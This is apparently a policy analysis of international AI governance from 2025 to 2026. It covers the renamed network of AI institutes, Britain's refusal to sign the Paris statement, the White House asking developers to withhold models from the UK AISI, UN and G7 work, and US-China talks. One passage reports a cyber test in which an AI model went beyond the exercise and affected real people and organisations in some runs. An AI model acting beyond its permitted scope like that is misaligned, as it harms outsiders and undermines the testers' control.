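CAISI had not left the network. In early December 2025 it hosted the other members in San Diego, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. There the members confirmed that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes would become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and made Britain its coordinator. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) describes the renaming as the latest of several similar changes.

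The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* said the official reason was to ensure that the science of measurement keeps up with the technology. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, called trust "the foundation of progress", and the release linked trust to adoption, jobs and growth. Neither he nor the institute's interim director, Adam Beaumont, mentioned a particular danger from AI.

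No published account shows who proposed the new name. It suits the United States best, because "measurement" and "standards" describe NIST's usual work and the administration had already removed "safety" from the name of its own institute. American officials may have asked for the change, or the other members may have guessed what their host would most easily accept. Either way, the pressure came from the administration's policy on the word "safety". Signing the Paris statement, which uses the word, would not have changed that policy.

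The other members also accepted Britain as coordinator, although it had not signed the Paris declaration. They included France, even though Britain's refusal had spoiled the end of the French summit ten months earlier. If the refusal had made Britain's testing partners lose confidence in it, they could easily have chosen another coordinator, such as Singapore, which had led all three joint tests.

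### From assessing risks to measuring abilities

In February 2026 the members published what they had agreed in San Diego, in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They listed eight areas of consensus, including sensible advice that is hard to object to. An evaluator should decide what a test is for before running it, describe the method well enough for others to repeat it, check the records for mistakes, and report the uncertainty in the results. Tests should also cover different languages and cultures, a point the second joint test had supported with evidence.

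The members left five questions open, including whether evaluations should use "risk models", meaning accounts of how the ability under test could lead to real harm. If a model can design a protein, for example, an evaluator with a risk model would ask which steps towards a weapon this makes easier, who could take them and what would still stop them. Some participants pointed out that plenty of tests have nothing to do with risk. But in November 2024 the same ten members had wanted a shared basis for assessing risks, and by 2026 they had not agreed whether a test needs a risk model at all.

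According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the network's consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts, including a draft guide to automated testing that it had recently released for comment. NIST said CAISI took part to spread practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". A week later in New Delhi, Michael Kratsios spoke against global governance. The administration evidently saw no contradiction, because governments that share technical methods remain free to decide what to do with the results.

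The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance document, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026). It is for third-party evaluators, which are organisations that test models for governments or businesses. It covers automated tests, in which software or another model marks the answers. Its recommendations include avoiding tests that are now so easy that every good model gets nearly full marks, watching for models that have seen the questions in training, and comparing a sample of the automated marks with human judgments. The last is good advice, because the joint tests found that judges could be lenient.

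The guidance on capability elicitation matters a great deal for frontier risk. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, for example by rewriting prompts that it has misunderstood or refused. An evaluator who words a question poorly may conclude that a dangerous model is harmless. The members say that answers should always be graded by the same rules, but that testing the limits of each model may require different prompts.

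But the members left out most of the tests that deal directly with severe harm. The guidance does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, studies of what a model tends to do when left to itself, or studies of human uplift. An uplift study might give one group of people a model and another group only the internet, and compare how far each gets with a task related to biological weapons. The guidance also excludes the interpretation of results, although shared interpretation was one of the four plans in the founding mission statement. Without shared interpretation, two institutes can get the same score and still disagree about whether the model is safe to release. The members say they may cover these subjects later, and they plan to work on agents next.

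The guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, the draft that CAISI had put out for comment, and refers readers to it repeatedly. The United States has therefore shaped the network's main product more than its record in the joint tests suggests, but it contributed less to the articles on open questions that accompanied the guidance. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises one by Singapore on testing whole AI systems, one by France on setting priorities when money is short, and one by Canada on what evaluators should disclose. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* also lists the EU AI Office as a contributor, but not the United States.

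### Did the signatories do more?

Eight of the network's ten members signed the Paris statement. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* names Australia, Singapore and the EU among the signatories, and the official list also includes Canada, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea. If the end-of-consensus view were right about joint testing, those eight would have kept testing together while the United States and Britain gradually dropped out. The table shows each member's choice in Paris and its recorded work. The columns on the joint tests follow Adan and colleagues.

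| Member | Paris statement | Test of February 2025 | Test of July 2025 | Other recorded work, to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Did not sign | Led on cybersecurity | Led on cybersecurity | Coordinator |
| United States | Did not sign | Comments on cybersecurity | Absent | Hosted San Diego; wrote the draft behind the guidance |
| Singapore | Signed | Led on languages | Led on fraud and leaks | Article; test with South Korea |
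| Japan | Signed | Helped lead on languages | Translation and checking | None found |
| Australia | Signed | Ran some tests | Ran some tests | Helped write the guidance |
| France | Signed | Gave a cybersecurity test | Ran some tests | Article |
| South Korea | Signed | Translation and checking | Ran some tests | Test with Singapore |
| EU | Signed | Comments on cybersecurity | Ran some tests | Article |
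| Canada | Signed | Translation and checking | Translation and checking | Article |
| Kenya | Signed | Translation and checking | Wrote ten tasks | None found |

Signing the Paris declaration did not predict how active a member was in the network's tests. Britain and Singapore were the most active throughout, and only Singapore had signed. The eight signatories range from Singapore, which ran most of the tests itself, to Canada and Kenya, which are not recorded as running a model in any of them. In February 2025 the EU, which had signed, did about as little as the United States.

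Expertise and equipment explain the pattern better. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes in charge of a test also ran the models, while others supplied translations, checking or new tasks. Kenya wrote ten tasks on fraud and phishing for the third test, but according to the reports, Singapore ran them. Adan and colleagues note that Canada is rich but was in much the same position, so money alone does not decide who runs the tests. They also can't tell whether Kenya or Canada wanted a larger part.

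Australia's participation is a small piece of evidence that the network's work grew in places. For the July 2025 test, Australia drew on researchers from its national science agency, a university and several private groups. A year later, it contributed to the guidance through its own institute, according to *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

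### Did the narrower agenda keep the Americans in?

The argument that the network has lost something important is based more on its subject matter than on its name. To set the shared thresholds that ministers had wanted in Seoul, governments need to measure what a model can do, work out how someone could cause harm with it, and agree where to set the limit. The network now works mainly on measurement, and its members have good rules for producing scores but no shared view on which scores should worry them.

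A defender of the narrower agenda would reply that measurement has to come first, because two governments can't share a threshold if their institutes get different results from the same model. The pilot had shown how easily that happens. Measurement was also the one part of the work that the Trump administration was willing to support. The network is the closest thing to a test of the narrow agenda that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had recommended, which the summits never tried. The United States stayed in the network, hosted a meeting and let the others build on its draft.

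The reply is reasonable, but it depends on a guess that Washington would otherwise have left the network. No American official is on record as threatening to leave. Keeping the United States in also brings smaller benefits now, because CAISI has had a difficult year. In a letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) complained that his department had removed one head of CAISI in April after four days. In July, the month of the Seoul meeting, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the next head, Chris Fall, had resigned.

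By November, CAISI still had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had staff reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). An institute in that state has little to share with its partners. Meanwhile, other members have come to rely on each other as well, and Britain and Canada have their own partnership. In September 2026, a dispute arose over AISI's access to American models.

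None of these problems resulted from the refusal to sign the Paris statement. Even if the United States had signed, Lutnick could still have reorganised the institute and dismissed its head, and CAISI could still have stopped publishing. The network's next planned guidance is about AI agents, the subject of the joint test that the United States missed.

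## Did Britain gain or lose by not signing?

Britain lost little by not signing the Paris statement, but it gained nothing reliable from Washington. AISI remained a leading tester of frontier models, and foreign governments kept working with it. But in September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI, even though Britain had stayed out of two international declarations that the Trump administration disliked.

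In 2025, critics claimed that Britain would lose credibility as a leader on AI safety, and that it had refused to sign in order to stay close to Washington. Both claims could be true, since a country that follows an ally can lose its reputation for independence.

### Britain's credibility after Paris

Full Fact warned that Britain was risking its credibility but did not say how to tell whether it had lost any. A loss should show in how others treat Britain. Foreign institutes would choose other partners, developers would share fewer models with AISI, and some of them would cite Paris as a reason.

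The other members of the institute network made Britain their coordinator ten months after the summit. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. Several other national institutes use AISI's free testing software, Inspect, as do independent evaluators in the United States. AISI has also persuaded specialists to work for less than companies would pay them.

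Cavanaugh and Camilleri also say that AISI's success led ten other countries to create similar bodies. This is weaker evidence, because most of those bodies already existed when Britain refused to sign. Overall, AISI's record shows that British credibility survived Paris, though it might have been higher if Britain had signed.

AISI's own testing probably put its reputation at greater risk. In August 2026 it reported on a cybersecurity exercise in which Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

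A government body that tests for dangerous behaviour should not expose outsiders to it, and AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default. AISI itself disclosed the incident, and in October it released a further investigation alongside Anthropic's. That openness may have limited the reputational damage among specialists. The episode is much more relevant than a missing signature to whether Britain should be trusted with dangerous models.

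The best evidence from another government came on 13 October 2026, when Britain renewed its AI security partnership with Canada, which had signed the Paris statement. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) builds on an agreement from May 2024. The two countries will develop compatible security standards, exchange more information about AI risks, and expand technical cooperation between their institutes. They will send sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand.

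Britain and Canada promise regular exchanges on what frontier models can do, but they are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated tests. Still, Canada chose to deepen its ties with Britain after it had signed the Paris declaration and Britain had not. Canada has run few tests of its own in the institute network, so AISI's expertise presumably mattered more to it than agreement on declarations.

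Full Fact was mainly worried about misinformation, and Britain's record on that is less impressive. It wanted the government to stop leaving companies to decide how to label and handle misleading AI-generated material. In September 2026 Andy Burnham, who had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July, announced a National Centre for Information Defence to detect and disrupt campaigns by hostile states, according to *UK PM Andy Burnham Tells UN* (2026). The centre may help against Russian forgeries, but it does not settle who decides what companies must label, and signing in Paris would not have settled that either.

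### Was Britain following Washington?

The prime minister's office denied in February 2025 that Britain was following the United States, but anonymous accounts suggested otherwise, and ministers never said what changes to the declaration they had wanted. Britain's later choices are the next best evidence of whether it decided independently, because a government that does so should sometimes sign agreements the United States rejects.

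Britain has departed from the American position at least once, in February 2026, when it backed the second International AI Safety Report and the United States declined to. But in the same month both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, although it met Britain's stated objections to the Paris declaration even less well than the Paris text had.

A closer repeat of Paris came in September 2026, when Norway and Finland led a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the UN General Assembly. More than 20 countries supported it, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, but Britain did not, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Britain could complain that the Paris statement neglected hard questions about security, but that complaint is harder to make about an initiative on frontier models.

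Darren Jones, Starmer's former chief secretary, gave an explanation that no minister had offered. He said Britain had special access to American models through AISI, "which is partly why" the government would want to stay in "lock step" with the United States. Jones was speaking from outside the government and about 2026, so his remarks do not confirm why Britain refused to sign in Paris. He still thought Britain should join the initiative and offer to broker an agreement with the Americans on how to apply it.

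Britain ended up on the same side as the United States on all three political declarations, but not on the scientific report. It seems to avoid public texts that would annoy Washington while continuing technical work that Washington has abandoned. This makes Britain's denial in February 2025 harder to believe, though its stated objections may also have been real.

### What closeness brought

The most visible result of the relationship was the Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding memorandum the two governments signed during Donald Trump's state visit in September 2025. It covered AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy, and provided for AISI and CAISI to work together on measuring the most advanced models. In December 2025 the United States suspended work on it because it was unhappy with wider trade talks, which also covered British food standards and Britain's tax on digital services.

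Britain probably did not need to refuse the Paris statement to get this deal. Japan and South Korea both signed the statement and still concluded technology prosperity deals with the United States in October 2025. The suspension also shows that a friendly position on AI counts for little when the Americans want something else. Even in full operation, the memorandum gave AISI no right to test an American model.

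In his UN speech on 22 September 2026, Burnham announced another arrangement, an AI defence partnership that Britain was developing with the United States to protect critical national infrastructure, such as power and water supplies. He met Trump at the UN that day. ABC News' *Andy Burnham seeks common ground with Trump at the UN* (2026) reported that he was looking for common ground with the president that week. Two days after the speech, Politico revealed that the White House had asked American companies to hold back models from Britain's testers.

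### How AISI lost access to new models

Leading developers had voluntarily let AISI test their models before release. Early testing gives developers a chance to fix dangerous flaws before customers have the model. Testers may also get a version without its usual safeguards, as AISI did with Mythos 5, so they can see what a criminal might achieve by getting around them.

The first warning came in June 2026, when the United States temporarily banned foreign users from Mythos 5 and the related model Fable 5. The US Department of Commerce was concerned that people could bypass the models' safeguards. That month, a peer pointed out in the House of Lords that decisions made overseas could now determine access to frontier AI, and asked what the government was discussing with its partners (*Artificial Intelligence: Global Governance*, republished by Westminster Brief, 2026). By July the Trump administration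 was also deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

The United States lifted the ban, but on 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that the company had never bypassed the institute before. American vetting organisations received the model. Anthropic said only a set of US organisations could use it for now, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to others at home and abroad. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, described fears of a growing "protectionist" trend among American developers.

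OpenAI, by contrast, let AISI test its Astra model that same week, which the company itself rated as having a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability. So in early September there did not yet appear to be a general ban on British testing, and the Cabinet Office said AISI was still working closely with Anthropic.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) also reported that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners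 received the models.

That reason makes some sense, because if a new model can find unknown weaknesses in American networks, the government has an interest in repairing them before anyone else has the model. But the senior official who spoke to Politico also gave a blunter justification, "Because they're American companies", and said this had been US policy for every new frontier model. AISI's test of Astra fits that account only if American agencies had already finished with the model.

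The timing also leaves some doubt about Anthropic's role. Butcher (2026) wrote in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the White House's order had prompted the company to restrict Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic had left AISI out more than three weeks before anyone reported the request. The White House may have asked privately before the launch, or Anthropic may have guessed what it wanted. The company declined to comment to Politico.

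By the time the story broke, the companies had also released more models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna came out on 22 September (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). If AISI had not already tested them, it had lost the chance to do so before their public release.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. According to Butcher's summary, AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, lobbied privately. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) presented the reversal as part of a softer American stance on international safety work. Two days earlier, Trump's new AI task force had said developers must report security incidents involving their models.

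Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption was longer for Mythos 5.1, which had been in use for 40 days when the Telegraph's story appeared. Neither Butcher nor The Straits Times says whether AISI then received Mythos 5.1.

Supporters of staying close to Washington could take some comfort that a British minister got a hearing and the Americans changed their minds within weeks. That may well reflect a good relationship, but nothing connects it to Britain's refusal to sign in Paris 20 months earlier. Neither that refusal nor Britain's absence from the Norwegian and Finnish initiative stopped the White House from making the request.

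### The law Britain did not pass

AISI could not object on legal grounds because it has no power to compel a company to hand over a model. Labour came to office in July 2024 promising binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models. In the week of the Paris summit, Peter Kyle was still saying that companies would have to submit models for testing.

Less than two weeks later, the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill, citing Labour sources who connected the delay to a wish to align with the Trump administration. This is the most direct link between British legislation and relations with Washington. In June 2025, however, it reported a further delay of at least a year because ministers wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright. American pressure, or fear of it, was therefore probably one of several causes. In November 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri still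 described AISI as dependent on the goodwill of developers.

A British law requiring companies to let AISI test any model before selling it in Britain would have helped somewhat. A developer that wanted British customers for a model such as Opus 5.5 would have had a strong reason to resist the White House's request, or at least to ask for an exception. But the law would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering it to British customers. The United States can also ban exports of a model, as it did in June, and a company could not break American export rules to comply with a British testing law.

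AISI therefore depends on developers being willing to share their models and on the American government letting them. Legislation could require developers to share, but Britain can only bargain for American permission. Close relations with the American government may help Britain bargain, and would probably help more if Britain also had a law to bargain with.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest making AISI less dependent on early access. They would like it to support British firms that check AI systems, and to study how governments could verify what developers and AI agents are doing. This would give AISI useful work that the White House could not interrupt, but Britain could not use that work to find out whether an American model due next month can break into a hospital's network.

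### What the Burnham government wants

In June 2026, Starmer's government told the House of Lords that the best approach was to keep working through multilateral forums and with individual partners, so that Britain could stay "agile" as the technology developed. Burnham has been more ambitious. In his UN speech (Burnham, 2026, *PM speech at UNGA*), he promised British leadership in a changing world. He wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to agree "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI in 2027.

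Burnham said that elected governments must make the fundamental decisions about AI, and that people should heed warnings that it could threaten humanity's existence. He asked for transparency and access as well as safe development, and offered new laws if needed to protect the British public. British officials have told companies that they expect full visibility of new models and have threatened to legislate if they do not get it.

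Burnham's G20 plan is a major change from February 2025, when Britain complained that a declaration written by others lacked clarity on global governance. It also differs sharply from American policy. Hours before Burnham spoke, Trump had told the same assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI. Britain had avoided the Norwegian and Finnish initiative, but its prime minister's proposal could be just as unwelcome in Washington. Burnham told critics that his plan would bring such initiatives together.

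Burnham presents Britain as an "honest broker" on good terms with the United States, the EU, China and India. Carter (2026), in *British PM Burnham touts AI alliance with US*, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, both reported this as the centre of his pitch. Staying out of the Norwegian and Finnish text may help him act as a broker with Trump, but it may also lead Norway, Finland and their supporters to question Britain's neutrality.

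The government has so far proposed little comparable at home. Narayan planned to say on 12 October that frontier developers could not be left to regulate themselves, and to announce amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. These would tighten the duty of companies that run critical infrastructure to report security breaches involving AI, but would not require a developer to give AISI a model. A House of Commons committee has gone further by asking Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic whether the law should require independent testing before release. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, has proposed banning the development of superintelligent AI in Britain, but private members' bills like his rarely pass without government support.

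In its announcement with Canada, three weeks after the UN speech, the Cabinet Office repeated that AI would be at the heart of the G20 presidency. It spoke of bringing "the right partners together on the key issues" but did not mention the single set of standards. The omission may only reflect the announcement's purpose, but Burnham will have to decide what to do if the United States, a G20 member, objects to them.

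## Where have governments discussed frontier risk since Paris?

Outside the summits, governments have discussed frontier risk at the United Nations, in the G7, in talks between Washington and Beijing, and in private between their security agencies. Western governments now rarely present a common position on it to the rest of the world, and at the UN the United States has voted against nearly all of its allies. But in December 2026 the United States and Britain were still sharing secret warnings about what AI companies had discovered, and the Trump administration had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents even with China. The broadest form of the end-of-consensus view, that Western agreement on frontier risk ended in all of these places as well as in summit declarations, therefore goes too far.

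### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue that the Paris signatories had supported six months earlier. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* gives their purpose as promoting sustainable development and bridging digital divides, which is closer to the Paris agenda than to Bletchley's. It also records that the United States cast the only vote against a resolution on another subject that day, so it apparently let the AI resolution pass without forcing a vote.

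When the UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The appointments passed 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against them, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American representative called the panel and the UN's dialogue on AI governance a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel but objected to an expert whom Russia had nominated and who, it said, helped to run a state-owned bank.

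Britain almost certainly voted in favour, since it did not vote against or abstain, and Newsday reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. Its representative said that the panel's legitimacy would depend on its independence and rigour, and urged the members to publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea joined the EU's statement of welcome, while Britain spoke separately.

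The United States and Britain, which both stayed out of the Paris statement, split in the vote on a subject that the statement covered. The American refusal in Paris is consistent with what the United States did later at the UN. Britain had complained in Paris of too little practical clarity on global governance, and at the UN it asked for clearer procedures but still took part.

The panel's members serve for three years. Its leaders are Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. The panel published its first report in July 2026, and *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises the findings. The panel found that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents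 lagged behind. It also found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent.

Frontier risk is only one part of the report, which also covers human rights, the economy, the environment and the mental health of people who use chatbots. The panel warned that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence of a danger is clear. But its chairs thought policy recommendations would politicise the panel's work, so they made none, and a government can accept every finding without acting.

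The Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) describes it as the first dedicated meeting on AI governance for all UN members. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that 163 of the 193 members sent delegations.

The United States considered the meeting outside the UN's competence but still attended at working level. It sent Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. The EU's speaker, Roberto Viola, wanted a credible scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

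One of the dialogue's four themes was "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", but most governments were more interested in capacity-building, meaning help with skills, equipment and institutions. In the more than 1,500 written submissions the organisers received before the meeting, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) likewise presents the dialogue as a discussion of the technological gap between the AI superpowers and everyone else.

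The session produced a summary by its two chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, and no text for governments to endorse. Some experts at a Brookings event later that month thought the session had stayed abstract, although several saw it as the first real chance for poorer countries to influence AI governance. Only one more session is mandated, in New York in May 2027, a month before the Geneva summit.

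China has meanwhile begun to build its own organisation. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will probably be based in Shanghai. Participants at the Brookings event noted that no Western country had joined, and some thought it was mostly for show. Its stated purpose is to help countries develop and use AI, so it doesn't yet offer much on frontier risk.

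### The G7

The G7 is a fairer test of Western agreement than the UN. All its members except the United States and Britain signed the Paris statement. When the G7 leaders met in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026, Macron also invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and Salesforce. They discussed regulation, networks and computing infrastructure over lunch.

The leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on children's safety online. It covers chatbots that adapt their language to a child's age and action against AI-generated images of sexual abuse. It also favours compatible rules among advanced economies over separate national ones. The United States and its allies can therefore still agree to bring their rules closer together, at least on a subject as popular as protecting children.

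The leaders agreed on much less about frontier risk. According to Tanner and colleagues, their other discussions of AI covered supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. Such sharing could help if, for example, an AI agent broke into a hospital network in one country and might do the same in another. But the leaders' texts do not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 programme that produced the 2023 code of conduct for developers.

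Officials had updated that programme's reporting framework, in which companies explain how they manage the risks of their systems, only a month earlier. The new version draws on more kinds of data. As in the network of safety institutes, specialists from the United States and its allies kept working together on a subject their leaders preferred not to mention.

The Trump administration has put more effort into Pax Silica, its alliance on supply chains. At the alliance's second summit, on 25 and 26 June, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement on the economic opportunities of AI. Germany and the EU both joined Pax Silica that month. So the two sides of the Paris disagreement still cooperate, but on trade and growth.

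Participants at the Brookings event said many members wanted to be sure of keeping their access to American frontier models. The US government had just held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, which gave these allies reason to worry that they might not get the models at all.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The United States and China discussed AI before the Paris summit. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of government in Washington.

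Donald Trump and Xi revived the idea when Trump visited China in May 2026. They agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that the first talks would cover the risks of the two countries' frontier models.

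U.S. and Chinese economic officials met in New York in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. They discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warnings of possible threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Trump was publicly rejecting such guardrails at the time, as Roytburg (2026) noted in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

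At the end of the visit, each government published its own account of the agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and the passages are almost identical. The two countries set up a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with another round due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Chinese text uses the term AI, while the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

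An incident channel could help in a crisis. If criminals used a Chinese model to attack an American power grid, a quick call might persuade Washington that the Chinese army was not responsible. But the two passages do not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. CBS News found no major breakthroughs at the summit, although analysts thought the new working groups might stop disputes from escalating.

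Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen. EconoTimes reported that Trump opposed global rules that might hold AI back, while Xi asked the two countries to address security risks together and keep AI under human control (*Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The news aggregator BigGo Finance reported an agreement on minimum guardrails but did not say what these were (*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026).

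The most specific claim came the next day from Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary. He said on television that the two presidents had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, added that neither side had explained how the reported agreement would work.

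The understanding Bessent described covers far more than the Lima one, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But Biden and Xi both affirmed the Lima understanding, while the public evidence for the newer one is mainly an interview with one side's treasury secretary. The two governments' written commitment is the September promise to keep talking and to set up a channel.

They also remain rivals. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Department of Commerce further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. In the same interview, Bessent argued that American companies needed to stay ahead because criminals and others were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

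### Can there be a Western consensus without the allies?

The talks with Beijing count against the broadest version of the view that consensus has ended. A government that saw no serious danger in frontier models would have little reason to discuss early warnings with its main competitor. The Trump administration objects to global rules and to the UN's role, but it will discuss particular dangers with a government whose cooperation it needs. Trump's own views are less clear, since he had also dismissed fears that AI might threaten humanity as a "sick conspiracy" to help China.

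But a bilateral channel does not preserve a Western consensus. Britain, France, Germany and Japan have no role in the September agreement. At Bletchley Park, they met with the United States and China and endorsed the same text. Now the United States deals with China directly, and its allies have to ask what the two governments discussed.

Two governments can also set up a channel without agreeing about much. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 because they had nearly gone to war over Cuba, and they went on disagreeing about almost everything else. Similarly, the AI channel shows that both governments want to avoid mistakes, but we can infer little from it about whether they agree on which models are too dangerous to release.

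The allies might still benefit from cooperation between the United States and China. Experts at the Brookings event in July doubted that the UN could achieve anything substantial that autumn unless the two countries first cooperated on specific problems, such as incidents involving models that anyone can download. Two months later, the two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents. If it works, other countries could ask for a similar channel or build on its definitions.

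Signing the Paris declaration made no visible difference to these discussions. China had signed and the United States had not, but 19 months later they agreed to the channel. Britain, which had not signed either, was not included.

### A secret warning about encryption

Britain did get some information from Washington in December 2026. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. Cryptography protects bank transfers, private messages and government secrets. The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

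Whitehouse said that the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. He refused to name the affected algorithms and referred questions about who had found the weaknesses to the NSA. (Anthropic had published separate research that week on a theoretical attack against newer forms of encryption.)

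The British prime minister's office agreed with the NSA that the danger to encryption was serious but neither imminent nor widespread (The News International, *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat*, 2026). The NCSC also gave organisations new advice in *Cryptographic agility* (2026), because cryptography was developing faster than people were used to. Agility means being able to replace a broken algorithm quickly.

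This is narrow, practical cooperation on frontier risk. AI companies had found something that could help an attacker, and the American government told its British partner before the details were public. The two governments then gave the same assessment within about a day of each other. They did not need a declaration to do this, and their intelligence partnership is decades older than the AI summits.

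However, Britain depended on the United States choosing to pass on what the companies had told it. Ten weeks earlier, the White House had used its position between the companies and Britain to ask developers to keep new models from British testers. A classified briefing to one ally also gives other Western governments no assurance that they will hear about the next discovery.

### Rules made at home

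Western governments have also made frontier rules without negotiating a common text, and some of those rules are similar. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to meet their legal duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter asks developers of the most capable models to assess dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and to report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article in the business publication The Paypers. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for critical incidents. Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *Illinois Raises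 the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as a first for an American state. Tanner and colleagues report that New York and California have coordinated their definitions of an AI incident. Neither the US federal government nor Britain has a comparable law, so on binding rules the EU now has more in common with California than with either of them.

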